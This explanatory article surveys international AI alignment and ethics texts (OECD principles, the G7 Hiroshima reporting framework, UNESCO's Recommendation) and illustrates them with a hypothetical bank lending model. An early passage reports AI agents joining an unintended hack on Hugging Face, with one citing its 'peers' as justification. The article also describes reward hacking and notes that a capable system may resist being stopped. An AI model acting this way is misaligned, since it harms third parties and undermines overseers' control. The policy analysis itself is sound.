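# International proposals for AI alignment and common ethical standards, and how far states agreed on them

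## What alignment and common ethics mean, and how states commit to them

International proposals for AI alignment and common ethical standards are attempts by governments, international organisations and groups of scientists to write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) that would hold in every country. They aim to ensure that AI systems do what their builders intended and stay within ethical limits, such as a ban on discrimination, wherever they run. In 2017, AI researchers produced an early set, the Asilomar AI Principles, under which highly autonomous systems should keep to human values. In May 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which now has 38 mostly wealthy member states, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The United Nations (UN), its cultural agency UNESCO, the Council of Europe, China, engineering bodies and a series of government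 summits have also produced texts, and separate talks deal with autonomous weapons.

### The narrow and the wide sense of alignment

In the narrow sense, AI alignment means that a system does what its designers or users intend. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) defines an AI as aligned "if it does that which we want it to do". This is difficult because a designer usually has to give the machine something it can measure, and the machine then pursues that measure. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives an example of this problem, which researchers call reward hacking. An AI agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game went in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

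Narrow failures can do more damage than that. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites the recent hack involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, which the evaluation group METR classed as a misalignment incident. AI agents noted that no one had intended the attack but took part anyway. One of them explained that the task was otherwise impossible and that its "peers" were doing it.

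In the wide sense, an aligned system must also keep to human values. Gabriel therefore splits the problem into a technical part (how to encode values so that a machine reliably acts on them) and a normative part (which values to encode). A system could be aligned with a person's instructions, intentions, preferences or interests, or with moral values. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) gives a good reason not to stop at instructions or intentions: these, like preferences, can be misinformed, irrational or unethical. For example, a system that serves a fraudster perfectly is aligned in the narrow sense. The same paper notes that alignment research has mostly dealt with one operator and one machine, whereas common ethical standards mainly concern the other people affected by the machine.

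### A bank's loan model

A made-up case shows how a system can meet one of the two demands but not the other. A bank trains a model to decide who gets a loan, and which type, and sets it the goal of maximising repayment.

The bank cannot wait ten years to find out which loans will be repaid, so it labels a loan as repaid in its training data if the borrower misses no payment in the first twelve months. But the bank also sells a loan with no payments due in the first year. Every such loan counts as a success regardless of who takes it, so training pushes the model towards granting them. Suppose that out of 1,000 loans, the bank's old method produced 950 successes on the twelve-month measure and 900 loans repaid in full, while the model produces 990 successes and 800 loans repaid in full. The model fails its designers in the same way as the boat, because it scores 40 more successes than the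 old method but produces 100 fewer fully repaid loans, which are what the bank cared about.

Now suppose the bank corrects the measure so that only full repayment counts, then retrains the model. This time borrowers repay 930 of 1,000 loans, as the bank wanted. The model receives each applicant's postcode but not their ethnicity, and in this city postcode predicts ethnicity fairly well. Past loans in some districts failed more often, perhaps because lenders had offered people there worse terms, so the model gives lower scores to everyone who lives in those districts. Two applicants with the same income, debts and credit record get different answers because of their address, and the refusals fall mostly on one ethnic group. The model now meets the bank's design goal but breaks a standard in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which says that those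 who deploy AI should respect non-discrimination and equality.

Whether the repaired model is also misaligned in the narrow sense depends on when the bank fixes its intention. One could argue afterwards that the bank never intended to discriminate, but Großmann warns that anyone who reads intentions back from outcomes can call almost any harm "unintended". Misalignment would then explain every failure, and nobody could test for it. He proposes fixing the target in advance, much as negligence law judges an act by what was knowable at the time. Here the bank wrote down only repayment, and the model met that target. Had the bank written "maximise repayment without disadvantaging any ethnic group", the same refusals would count as a failure in both senses. A common ethical standard in effect adds that condition to everybody's target, including the targets of banks that would not have chosen it.

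Somebody still has to decide whether the clause requires the bank to drop postcodes, equalise approval rates between groups, or equalise the rate of wrong refusals. Großmann gives a smaller example from work on removing bias from language software, where researchers cut the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". They had to decide by judgement, not measurement, which associations were harmful stereotypes. Disagreements between countries are wider, and Gabriel concludes that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, without first settling which morality is true. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but thinks it moves the difficulty to defining a fair process. Negotiation between states is one candidate, but it is obviously flawed because governments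 do the negotiating, and some represent their populations much better than others.

### Why the international texts lean towards ethics

The bank has its own reason to fix the first fault, because it is losing money, but no comparable reason to fix the second. As one would expect, outside rules mostly concentrate on the second.

Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, analysed 13 AI texts from international bodies, including the OECD, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe. They coded six of the texts by hand and found 75 concepts, 18 of which appeared in all six. They list human or fundamental rights among the main concepts for five of the six texts, human oversight for two, and alignment for none. Because eight of the 13 texts come from the European Union and a list of main concepts leaves out detail, these findings are decent evidence of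 what such texts emphasise but weak evidence that a concept is absent from them.

Narrow alignment does appear under other names. Under the OECD principle on robustness and safety, systems should "function appropriately" in normal use and in foreseeable misuse. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that shows "undesired behaviour". These provisions cover the loan model with the broken measure, but they are mostly about what to do once a system has gone wrong, and give developers little help in making a system pursue the right goal from the start.

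Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the narrow problem first and states can supply the values afterwards. Reinforcement learning, the training method he had mainly in view, teaches a system to maximise a reward. That suits moral theories that also maximise something, such as utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total happiness. Rights forbid certain acts against a person however large the gain to others, and Gabriel thought it might be hard to guarantee such limits in a system trained to maximise a score. Developers have since begun training models on written principles as well, which fits rights better, but Großmann notes that the model still has to generalise from those principles to situations it never met in training. Because the international texts rely heavily on rights, the states behind them are depending on engineering that is still unfinished.

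### The legal forms, from weakest to strongest

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, intended to create legal rights and duties. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, that intention, not the document's title, determines whether it is a treaty. Agreed texts without that intention are soft law, which states expect one another to follow but have no legal duty to.

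A declaration is usually the least binding form of commitment. States often choose the word to signal that they are stating aspirations and taking on no obligations. The United Nations lists some exceptions. The 1984 Joint Declaration of Britain and China on Hong Kong was a treaty. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was not binding at first, but its provisions later became binding as customary law, which develops from what states consistently do and accept as binding. This is probably the best precedent for anyone who hopes that non-binding AI principles will become binding over time.

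A code of conduct is addressed to companies. The OECD's guidelines for multinational firms are a long-standing example from outside AI. OECD Watch's *Why are the OECD Guidelines important?* describes them as recommendations that companies have no legal duty to follow. But the governments that sign up commit to promoting the guidelines and to running national offices that, among other things, handle complaints.

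A recommendation, in this technical sense, is a text that an international organisation adopts and addresses to governments. The OECD describes its own recommendations as not legally binding but as a political commitment, with an expectation that governments will do their best to carry them out. (The OECD can also adopt decisions, which are binding on every member that does not abstain. For AI it chose the weaker instrument.)

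A resolution of the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, is also legally only a recommendation. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* states that only Security Council resolutions can be legally binding. Ranking General Assembly resolutions above the other non-binding forms is therefore a judgement about political weight. That judgement is debatable, because UNESCO, which adopted the recommendation on AI, has about as wide a membership.

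Binding law begins with the framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the detail for later. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a chapter on treaty design for AI, describes a two-step process in which states first accept loosely specified obligations and then fill them in through protocols. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is a framework convention. This approach lets states agree on something before they settle the hard parts, but they may never agree on the protocols.

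A protocol of this kind is a treaty that adds specific duties to an existing convention. The standard example of success is the protection of the ozone layer, where a 1985 framework convention led to the Montreal Protocol within two years. A protocol's duties are harder to evade than those of its parent convention because they are more definite, though they are no more binding. A protocol applies only to states that join it, so a country can belong to the convention but not the protocol.

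All of these forms except codes of conduct are addressed to governments first. A treaty on AI would normally apply to the bank only after the bank's country had passed a law or a regulator had acted. The European Union's AI Act is different because it is an EU regulation, which, as Golpayegani and colleagues explain, binds private companies as well as governments without any further national law. Other international bodies cannot make rules that bind companies in this way.

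### From draft to enforcement

Negotiators first draft a text and then adopt it. Adoption fixes the wording but does not commit any state to it. Under the general law of treaties, a conference adopts a text by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. If 120 states vote, a text can pass with 40 against. Some bodies instead work by consensus, which means that a single objection from a participating state blocks a decision. The talks on autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons work this way.

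The General Assembly prefers consensus but does not require it. Member states spend hours on the wording of a draft so that they can adopt it without a vote, but they can still vote if that fails. Consensus tends to win broader support but weaken the wording. A vote allows stronger wording, but the outvoted states may be the ones whose companies build the technology. Outvoted states can also stay out of a treaty, which limits what a vote on its text can achieve.

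States next sign the treaty. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind a state to its terms, though the United Nations notes that a signatory must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state agrees to be bound by ratifying the treaty, usually after its parliament has approved the text and passed any laws it needs. When ratifying or earlier, a state may enter a reservation, a statement exempting it from particular provisions, as long as the treaty allows it and the reservation does not contradict the treaty's purpose.

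The treaty enters into force once its conditions are met, typically a set number of ratifications, and only for the states that have consented. This can take years. The 1969 convention that codified these rules did not enter into force until January 1980. A companion convention of 1986, covering treaties with international organisations, had not entered into force when the UN published its guide in 1999.

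Enforcement varies most of all. No world police force enforces treaties in general, so much depends on what the parties wrote into the text (reports to a committee, inspections, a court) and on whether national regulators and judges apply it.

### Six stages of commitment

These steps and the soft forms make up a scale for comparing proposals that otherwise have little in common. The right-hand column shows how the scale applies to a rule against using proxies for ethnicity in lending models.

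| Stage | What has happened | The lending rule at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A government, organisation or group of experts has published a text | Scientists call for the rule |
| Adopted as principles | States have approved a non-binding text | Governments endorse the rule; the bank has no new duty |
| Reported on | States or an international body regularly publish what governments have done about it | Other countries can see that the bank's government has done nothing |
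| Signed as law | States have signed a binding treaty | The government has promised not to undermine the rule; the bank still has no new duty |
| In force | Enough states have ratified | Governments that ratified must apply the rule at home |
| Enforced | A court, regulator or treaty body has acted on a breach | The bank has to change its model or pay |

A proposal need not pass through every stage. A recommendation normally gets no further than the third. The OECD's recommendation has already reached that stage, since a committee reported to the OECD Council on its implementation in 2024 and must keep doing so. States can sign a treaty without any earlier reporting on implementation. For the two legal stages, the number of states also has to be counted, because a treaty in force among a handful of states with no large AI developers may change very little. If a country punishes the bank under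 a law it would have passed anyway, the rule is enforced, but the international text contributed little to that result.

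## The OECD, G20 and G7 principles

The OECD took about a year to turn the idea of a Recommendation into an adopted text. In May 2018 its committee on digital policy agreed to set up a group of more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the experts' work into a draft and approved it in mid-March 2019, and ministers adopted it on 22 May. According to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019), the OECD's 36 members at the time and six partner countries signed up at once. The text created no legal duties, which probably made it easier for them to agree.

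### What the five principles require

The first half of the OECD's text sets out five principles, mainly for "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active part in building, deploying or running a system:

1. **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality.
2. **The rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.** AI actors should respect these throughout a system's life, with safeguards such as human oversight.
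3. **Transparency and explainability.** People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those it harms should get enough information to challenge the result.
4. **Robustness, security and safety.** Systems should work properly and pose no unreasonable risk, including under foreseeable misuse.
5. **Accountability.** AI actors should answer for how their systems work, keep data and decisions traceable, and manage risks in every phase.

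If a bank's model refuses an applicant because of her postcode, the second principle gives her the general standard of non-discrimination. The third is probably more useful to her, because under it the bank should give her the information she needs to contest the refusal. But the bank is expected to explain plainly which factors led to the refusal only "where feasible and useful". Similar qualifiers appear throughout the text, including "as appropriate", "based on their roles" and "consistent with the state of the art". They let one document cover both chatbots and medical scanners, but they would also let the bank defend nearly any explanation it gave her.

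The second half says governments should invest in AI research, build data and computing infrastructure, adapt their regulation, prepare workers and cooperate internationally. Much of this is about expanding AI, which matters later when counting what governments have done.

### The G20 version, and who is still outside

In June 2019, at their summit in Osaka, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles that drew on the OECD's. (The OECD's legal text uses "welcomed", while its later implementation report uses the stronger "endorsed".) The G20 includes China, Russia, India and other states that do not belong to the OECD, so a text by mostly wealthy democracies now had the approval of governments with very different ideas about rights and democracy. This is evidence that the wording was widely acceptable, but much weaker evidence that states agreed on what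 the words mean, since each government could interpret them in its own way and, as Golpayegani and colleagues note, the G20 text places no direct legal obligation on anyone.

Nor did the G20 states thereby join the OECD's Recommendation, which is open to non-members but requires a separate step. In its report on the first five years, the OECD (2024) counted 46 adherents at the end of 2023: its 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, which makes 47, and 47 is also the number that the OECD gives on its overview of the principles. (Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) put Saudi Arabia among ten non-members, which would make 48. The OECD's figure fits the named countries better.)

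Five of the G20's 19 countries are still not on that list: China, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa. India does work with the OECD through the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that merged its work with the OECD's in 2024. The partnership has had 46 members since February 2026, by the OECD's count. China and Russia have accepted the G20 principles but have not committed to the OECD's Recommendation, and the OECD's review of how adherents carry it out does not cover them.

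### Where alignment comes in

Two passages of the Recommendation bear directly on alignment, though it never uses the word. One is the definition of an AI system. The OECD's original 2019 text described such a system as working towards "human-defined objectives". Since November 2023, the text has defined it as a machine-based system that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions.

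Under the old wording, an objective was something a person had set. The new wording also allows for objectives that a system picked up in training and nobody wrote down, which are the source of many alignment failures. But the definition only determines which systems the text covers. It includes systems whose implicit objectives differ badly from what their developers wanted, and it does not classify that difference as a fault.

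The other passage, the clause on "undesired behaviour" from May 2024, comes closer to treating it as one. It calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", so that systems showing such behaviour can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". This wording is looser than a demand for an off switch, though it is easy to read that way and governments could use it to ask for one. In the OECD's background note on the revision, the override happens "by human interaction", but those words are not in the clause, so a company could use one AI system to stop another and still comply.

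"Undesired" is also vague. When the loan model favoured loans with no payments due in the first year, the bank wanted it to stop. When the retrained model marked down whole districts, the applicants objected but the bank was content. The other principles suggest that the applicants' objection should count too, but the clause does not specify who decides which behaviour is undesired.

A harder problem is that the clause assumes the mechanism will work once it exists. A capable system pursuing a goal has some reason to avoid being stopped, because being stopped would keep it from reaching the goal. The Recommendation has no separate provision for that case. Most of the other 2024 safety changes concern how people use AI, such as use outside the intended purpose and deliberate or accidental misuse.

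The timetable for revisiting any of this is slow. The committee must next report to the OECD Council within five years of the revision, so by May 2029, and after that at least every ten years. (Nothing stops it from reporting sooner, and it did update the definition ahead of schedule in 2023.)

### What the uptake figures measure

According to the OECD's 2024 report, only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017. By January 2024, 41 of the 46 adherents had one and three more were writing one. The OECD's database then held 1,020 AI policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, of which the adherents and the European Union had reported 850.

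That comes to roughly 18 initiatives for each adherent and 7 for each of the other jurisdictions. Adherents are on average richer and have larger governments, so they would probably have reported more even without the Recommendation. The figures come from national officials, whom the OECD invites twice a year to describe their own governments' policies. An initiative can also be a research budget or a training scheme, which is little evidence that any AI system became fairer or safer. The OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* states that more than 1,000 initiatives "follow the OECD AI Principles", which seems too generous because the total includes initiatives from countries that never adhered.

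Explicit borrowing from the OECD principles is better evidence of their influence. The 2024 report lists the British and Israeli governments' AI principles, which reflect the OECD's, and national strategies in Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye that build on them. Officials in these countries evidently consulted the text. It is mostly unknown whether their strategies then changed anything, because monitoring and evaluation of national strategies are "still rare", according to the same report.

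### How the definition got into binding law

The OECD's clearest legal success is its one-sentence definition of an AI system. According to the 2024 report, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both adopted the updated version. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, nine months after the OECD changed the wording. A company has duties under the Act only if what it sells or uses falls within the Act's terms, so a definition that governments first agreed without legal force now helps determine whether a regulator can fine a company. The convention uses the same definition for states that ratify it.

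Legislators copied a definition from the OECD Recommendation into new law, but the Recommendation itself remains non-binding. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gained its force through custom instead.

There are reasons not to make too much of this case. The influence probably ran in both directions. EU institutions began their final negotiations on the AI Act in June 2023, and the OECD attributes its revision that autumn to a "window of opportunity", without explaining how it arose. The OECD also replaced "real" environments with "physical" ones partly to match "other international processes". In addition, 24 of the 47 adherents are EU members, so largely the same governments agreed to the same definition twice. Agreeing on the definition was also the easier task, because it settles only questions of scope, such as whether lending software counts as AI. The EU had to work out for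 itself what a bank using such software must do, and the OECD principles supplied no penalties.

A shared definition still has practical value. If countries defined AI differently, a company could face a duty in one country for a product that another did not regard as AI, and governments would struggle to compare their rules. The OECD lists the United States and the United Nations among the other users of its definition.

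### The G7's code for developers

The Recommendation covers every kind of AI and is addressed mainly to governments. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, wanted more specific guidance for companies developing the newest generative systems. Under Japan's presidency, it launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI.

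The code's 11 actions cover finding and testing for risks, securing systems, publishing information about them, internal governance, handling incidents, marking AI-generated content so that people can trace its origin, safety research, and work that serves wider human interests. The code is much closer to a list of tasks than the OECD's principles are, and one can at least ask a company whether it has done them.

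Italy's G7 presidency called on the OECD to develop ways of monitoring how companies apply the code, according to *OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting framework* (2024). After a pilot, the OECD opened a reporting framework on 7 February 2025.

A participating company answers a set of structured questions about its practices. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires it to attest, at intervals of twelve months or less, that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD publishes the answers in full under the company's name. The submissions are not long. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), named for the Hiroshima AI Process, lists 2025 submissions of 10 pages from the Japanese AI company ABEJA, 18 from Hitachi and 23 from Amazon.

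The OECD states that it does not review or verify companies' submissions before publishing them, and that the companies alone are responsible for the content.

Participation has been reasonable but uneven. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists 13 companies that made commitments at the launch, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other eight are mostly Japanese. The OECD published 25 reports that year. In May 2026 it released a simpler version 2.0 of the framework, aimed especially at small and medium-sized firms. The OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had promised to use it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Cohere, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google had both reported in 2025 but were not on the new list, although they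 could still submit later. Neither list includes Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer.

According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, 31 reports came in between June and September 2026. That is more than in all of 2025, but well short of the number of pledges. The OECD had asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis, but is now accepting them until 15 January 2027.

### The questions about agents

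Version 2.0 also includes questions about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a browser or a company's databases. This is the part of the framework most relevant to alignment, because a system with a wrong objective does more damage when it can act on it. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, gives the first results. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 described how their risk management covers agents over a system's lifetime.

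Only eight organisations assess the model together with its tools, the data and memory it can reach, the systems it connects to and the work it is part of. If a bank lets an agent handle loan applications, a test of the model alone might show that it gives sensible answers about credit. The test would not show that the agent can also change a customer's records, or that it will do so if that is the quickest way to close a case. Size does not seem to be the obstacle, since one of the organisations that look at an agent's tools and connections is a micro-enterprise, which checks what each tool "could do without human action".

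These numbers are self-reported, so some of the other 18 may assess their whole systems without having mentioned it, and some of the eight may do so less thoroughly than their answers suggest. The 31 also chose to take part, so the share among all companies that use agents is probably lower.

### Whether voluntary reports prove anything

The obvious complaint is that companies decide whether to report and what to include, and nobody checks either. A bank could truthfully write "We test our lending model for bias" whether it audits every refusal or ran one quick test. Companies with the worst practices can choose not to report. Bogen and colleagues, whose study of the first round was published by the US think tank Brookings, share part of this concern. They found that the format made submissions hard to compare and that the reports' intended audience was unclear, and they recommended stronger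 verification.

Defenders of the framework reply that it was never meant as an audit. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, says participants told the OECD that the exercise helped them build skills and coordinate internally. This is plausible, since a company has to find out who is responsible for what before it can report, and the Brookings study also found internal benefits. But the evidence is largely the word of companies that chose to report, which is the weakness critics had already pointed out.

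A better reply is that the answers are public, signed and dated. If one of OpenAI's agents takes part in another attack like the one on Hugging Face, anyone can compare what happened with what the company had reported about its controls. A false answer would then damage the company's reputation and, depending on the country's law on misleading statements, might also have legal consequences. Version 2.0 makes such comparisons easier because several questions now combine tick-boxes with a written description. It also partly addresses the complaint about comparability, but not the one about verification.

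Overlap with binding law could do more for the reports' credibility than anything in the framework itself. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, mapped the version 2.0 questions to EU rules and found that 80% refer to requirements those rules also cover. The match was strong or partial in 58% of those cases, so a little under half of all the questions (0.80 × 0.58 ≈ 46%) have a reasonably close counterpart in EU rules. A company that has to comply with the EU rules can reuse the same evidence for both, and on those questions it would risk trouble by giving the public and the regulator different answers. A company with no business in the EU doesn't face that risk, so readers have to take its answers on trust.

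## UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

UNESCO has about four times as many members as the OECD's text has adherents, and its members include China, Russia, India and Iran. In November 2019 its General Conference, where every member state has a vote, asked for a recommendation on the ethics of AI, and it adopted one on 23 November 2021. The recommendation has the same legal form as the OECD's, but it also rules out specific uses of AI.

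### From the experts' draft to the adopted text

In March 2020, UNESCO's Director-General appointed 24 independent experts from all the organisation's regions to draft the Recommendation. They worked online because of the pandemic and finished a first draft in six weeks. After a public consultation that summer, UNESCO sent a revised draft to governments in September, and 48 member states commented. Governments then negotiated the text online between April and June 2021.

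According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), the first week of talks covered only a very small part of the draft Recommendation, so governments added 12 days of consultations, in which they went through more than 300 amendments. Natorski (2024), in *Compromise in multilateral negotiations and the global regulation of artificial intelligence*, describes intense negotiations over every detail.

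The table compares the experts' first draft, UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), with the final text, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

| Subject | First draft, May 2020 | Adopted text, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | States should apply the provisions | States should apply them "on a voluntary basis" |
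| International law | States should consider an international legal framework for AI | The chapter on governance no longer mentions one |
| Surveillance | No clause | No AI for social scoring or mass surveillance |
| Life-and-death decisions | No clause | "As a rule", people should not cede them to AI |
| Code and datasets | Transparency does not usually include sharing them | Serious threats to human rights may require sharing them |
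| Safety research | Should help "avoid catastrophic harms" | Should cover "potential safety and security risks" |

The text became weaker as an instrument, but several of its specific demands became stronger. These changes are probably connected, since it is easier to accept strict wording when nobody can enforce it. Russia proposed adding the words "on a voluntary basis", and the others agreed, although several thought the point was obvious. When Russia and Iran also wanted the paragraph on open data to refer to domestic legislation, a large majority refused, partly because the text was already non-binding. Delegates used the same argument against weakening the passage on businesses.

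Disputes over rights led to weaker wording. The experts' second draft, which UNESCO (2020) sent to governments that September, gave people a "right to be aware" when an algorithm was behind a decision. Some governments wanted to recognise only the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so the adopted text says only that people "should be fully informed". It still describes privacy as a right. The second draft also named sexual orientation and gender identity among the grounds on which nobody should face discrimination. The adopted list omits both and ends with "any other grounds". The adopted list of ethical issues also omits "weaponization" and instead mentions "dual use", the military use of civilian technology.

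Russia and Iran lost some of these arguments. They wanted to delete a reference to the "precedence" of human rights in a paragraph under which states should also consider local customs and religious traditions. The other delegates saw the paragraph as a delicate compromise and kept the wording. Iran also failed to add a reference to "unilateral coercive measures", meaning sanctions.

The change to safety research matters most for alignment in the narrow sense. The first draft connected such research to "long-term AI" and catastrophe, while the adopted text asks for research into safety risks in general. Governments may not have been responsible for this change, because the experts' second draft had already dropped the phrase about catastrophic harms from its safety principle. The first draft also had a policy goal that began "Ensure alignment", meaning alignment with values such as human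 rights and diversity, but the adopted text has no goal under that name.

### What the text demands, and of whom

The Recommendation has 141 paragraphs and sets out four values, ten principles and 11 policy areas. The values are human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. The last draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people are human through other people. The British delegation had asked where this value came from. The principles make the values more specific, and most resemble the OECD's. The policy areas list what governments should do in fields including data, labour markets, gender, culture and health.

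The Recommendation's best-known sentence is in its principle on proportionality: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." The text defines neither term, but social scoring usually means rating people on their general behaviour and treating them better or worse because of the score. The chapter on data policy asks states to protect privacy, "including addressing concerns such as surveillance", but not to ban either practice. A government could claim to have met this request with almost any privacy law.

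The Recommendation calls for "final human determination" where a decision may involve life and death or would be hard to reverse. It also states that people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI; the words "as a rule" leave room for exceptions. Global Partners Digital, a group that works on human rights and technology, had criticised an earlier version in *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021). The group wanted a human to have the final say wherever AI seriously affects someone's rights, for example in criminal sentencing. The adopted wording partly meets this demand, since a long prison sentence is hard to reverse, but it is less clear that it covers a refused loan.

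More broadly, GPD feared that a text about "ethics" would give governments a vaguer alternative to human rights law, which already covers discrimination and privacy. It also counted around 100 policy recommendations with no order of priority, with impact assessment and human oversight listed alongside advice on museums. In a second piece under the same title, GPD (2021) found the final text much more firmly grounded in human rights law and welcomed the surveillance clause. The final text still lacks an order of priority. It devotes 83 of its 141 paragraphs to policy but gives no guidance on where a government with few officials should start.

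Only a minority of the Recommendation's demands affect how engineers build a system. Under these, developers should choose a method with rigorous scientific foundations, make algorithms explainable, design systems so that auditors can trace what happened, build in privacy from the start, and make all reasonable efforts to avoid bias. If a system might endanger human rights, they should test it broadly before putting it on the market.

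An applicant whom a bank refused because of her postcode would do better under UNESCO's Recommendation than under the OECD's. She should be able to see the reasons for a decision that affects her rights and put her case to a staff member who can correct it. The OECD's qualifier "where feasible and useful" does not apply. But if the bank ignores her, she has only the remedies that national law provides.

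The Recommendation does less to address a system that pursues the wrong goal. Its principle on human oversight mainly requires that some person or company always answer for what an AI system does. For the same reason, governments agreed that AI systems should not have legal personality, although Japan did not want to close the discussion permanently. A company could record exactly who was responsible for an AI agent and still be unable to stop it, and the principle has no equivalent of the OECD's later clause on overriding or retiring a system that misbehaves.

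### How the two assessment tools work

In 2023 UNESCO published the two assessment tools promised in the Recommendation. Russia had reserved its position on them during the negotiation. It wanted both to be available only "upon request" and argued that evaluation was not UNESCO's job. Other states pointed out that the text already limited UNESCO's help to "interested Member States". A government can therefore avoid an assessment by not asking for one.

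The Readiness Assessment examines a country. It works roughly like this:

1. A government agrees to take part, and a national team carries out the work with UNESCO's support.
2. The team gathers statistics, laws and expert opinion on five dimensions of the country: legal, social and cultural, economic, scientific and educational, and technological. It might ask whether a data protection law exists, who enforces it, and how many people have a usable internet connection.
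3. It works out how far the country has come on each dimension. There is no pass mark, and the Recommendation treats readiness as something that changes over time.
4. It writes a report with recommendations, which the government may follow or ignore.

The Ethical Impact Assessment examines a single project. UNESCO designed it mainly for public bodies that buy AI, so suppose that the bank with the lending model belongs to the state. UNESCO's questionnaire begins with the purpose of the project and then goes through the principles. Together with the Recommendation's own paragraphs on assessment, this gives the bank the following work:

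1. It asks whether it needs AI to judge loan applications at all, and if so, which method suits the task.
2. It checks whether the model would violate the state's human rights obligations. If it would, the Recommendation tells the government to prohibit its use.
3. It works out who could gain or lose, and consults them, including people in the districts that the model marks down.
4. It tests the model before launch, if necessary in real conditions. Comparing applicants who differ only in their postcode would reveal the discrimination quickly.
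5. It decides how to prevent the harms it has found, for instance by removing postcodes and appointing staff who can reverse a refusal.
6. It brings in outside reviewers, publishes the assessment "where appropriate", and keeps monitoring the model in use.

This is the only one of the two tools that examines an actual AI system, so it could catch failures of alignment as well as of ethics, but only if the testers check for the right things. The model that favoured loans with no payments in the first year, for example, would score very well if they measured repayment over twelve months. The bank also assesses its own project and has an interest in approving it, so the assessment's reliability depends heavily on how independent the outside reviewers are. GPD also saw a risk that an "ethical" assessment would distract from assessments based purely on human rights.

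### How much governments and companies have done

UNESCO reports that in 2024 it helped 60 member states, a little under a third of its members, work the Recommendation's principles into their laws and policies. That is a respectable number for a voluntary text. But the figure counts countries that received help, so it does not show how many completed a Readiness Assessment or then changed a law, or whether any public body dropped an AI project after assessing its impact.

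The evidence on companies is less encouraging. A UNESCO report on how companies govern AI, summarised in Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, found that 31% claimed to have AI training programmes, but only 12% offered structured training with comprehensive coverage. Training is a weak proxy for ethical conduct, but it is one of the easiest measures to adopt, so companies that skip it have probably not taken the harder ones either. The report also concluded that companies were sidelining human rights and environmental effects when they managed AI risks. Companies can use UNESCO's AI Company Data Initiative to compare their practices with the Recommendation.

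In Riyadh in September 2026, UNESCO, Saudi Arabia and a research centre on AI ethics announced a new declaration calling for more international cooperation on "ethical, safe and sustainable" AI, according to allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026).

### Is the text universal?

Other organisations have described the Recommendation in sweeping terms. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, writes in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that the Recommendation "commits all 194 Member States" to its principles. IRCAI, an AI research centre linked to UNESCO, writes in *UNESCO publishes official proceedings from the Global Forum* that it is the first "universally recognized framework" for AI ethics.

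UNESCO had 193 members when it adopted the text, the same number as the UN, but the two memberships differed. UNESCO included the Cook Islands, Niue and Palestine, which were not UN members, and lacked the United States, Israel and Liechtenstein, which were. The United States and Israel had left UNESCO at the end of 2018. American officials followed the negotiation as observers, but the United States, which had the most important AI companies, had no vote on the result. It rejoined in July 2023, bringing UNESCO's membership to 194.

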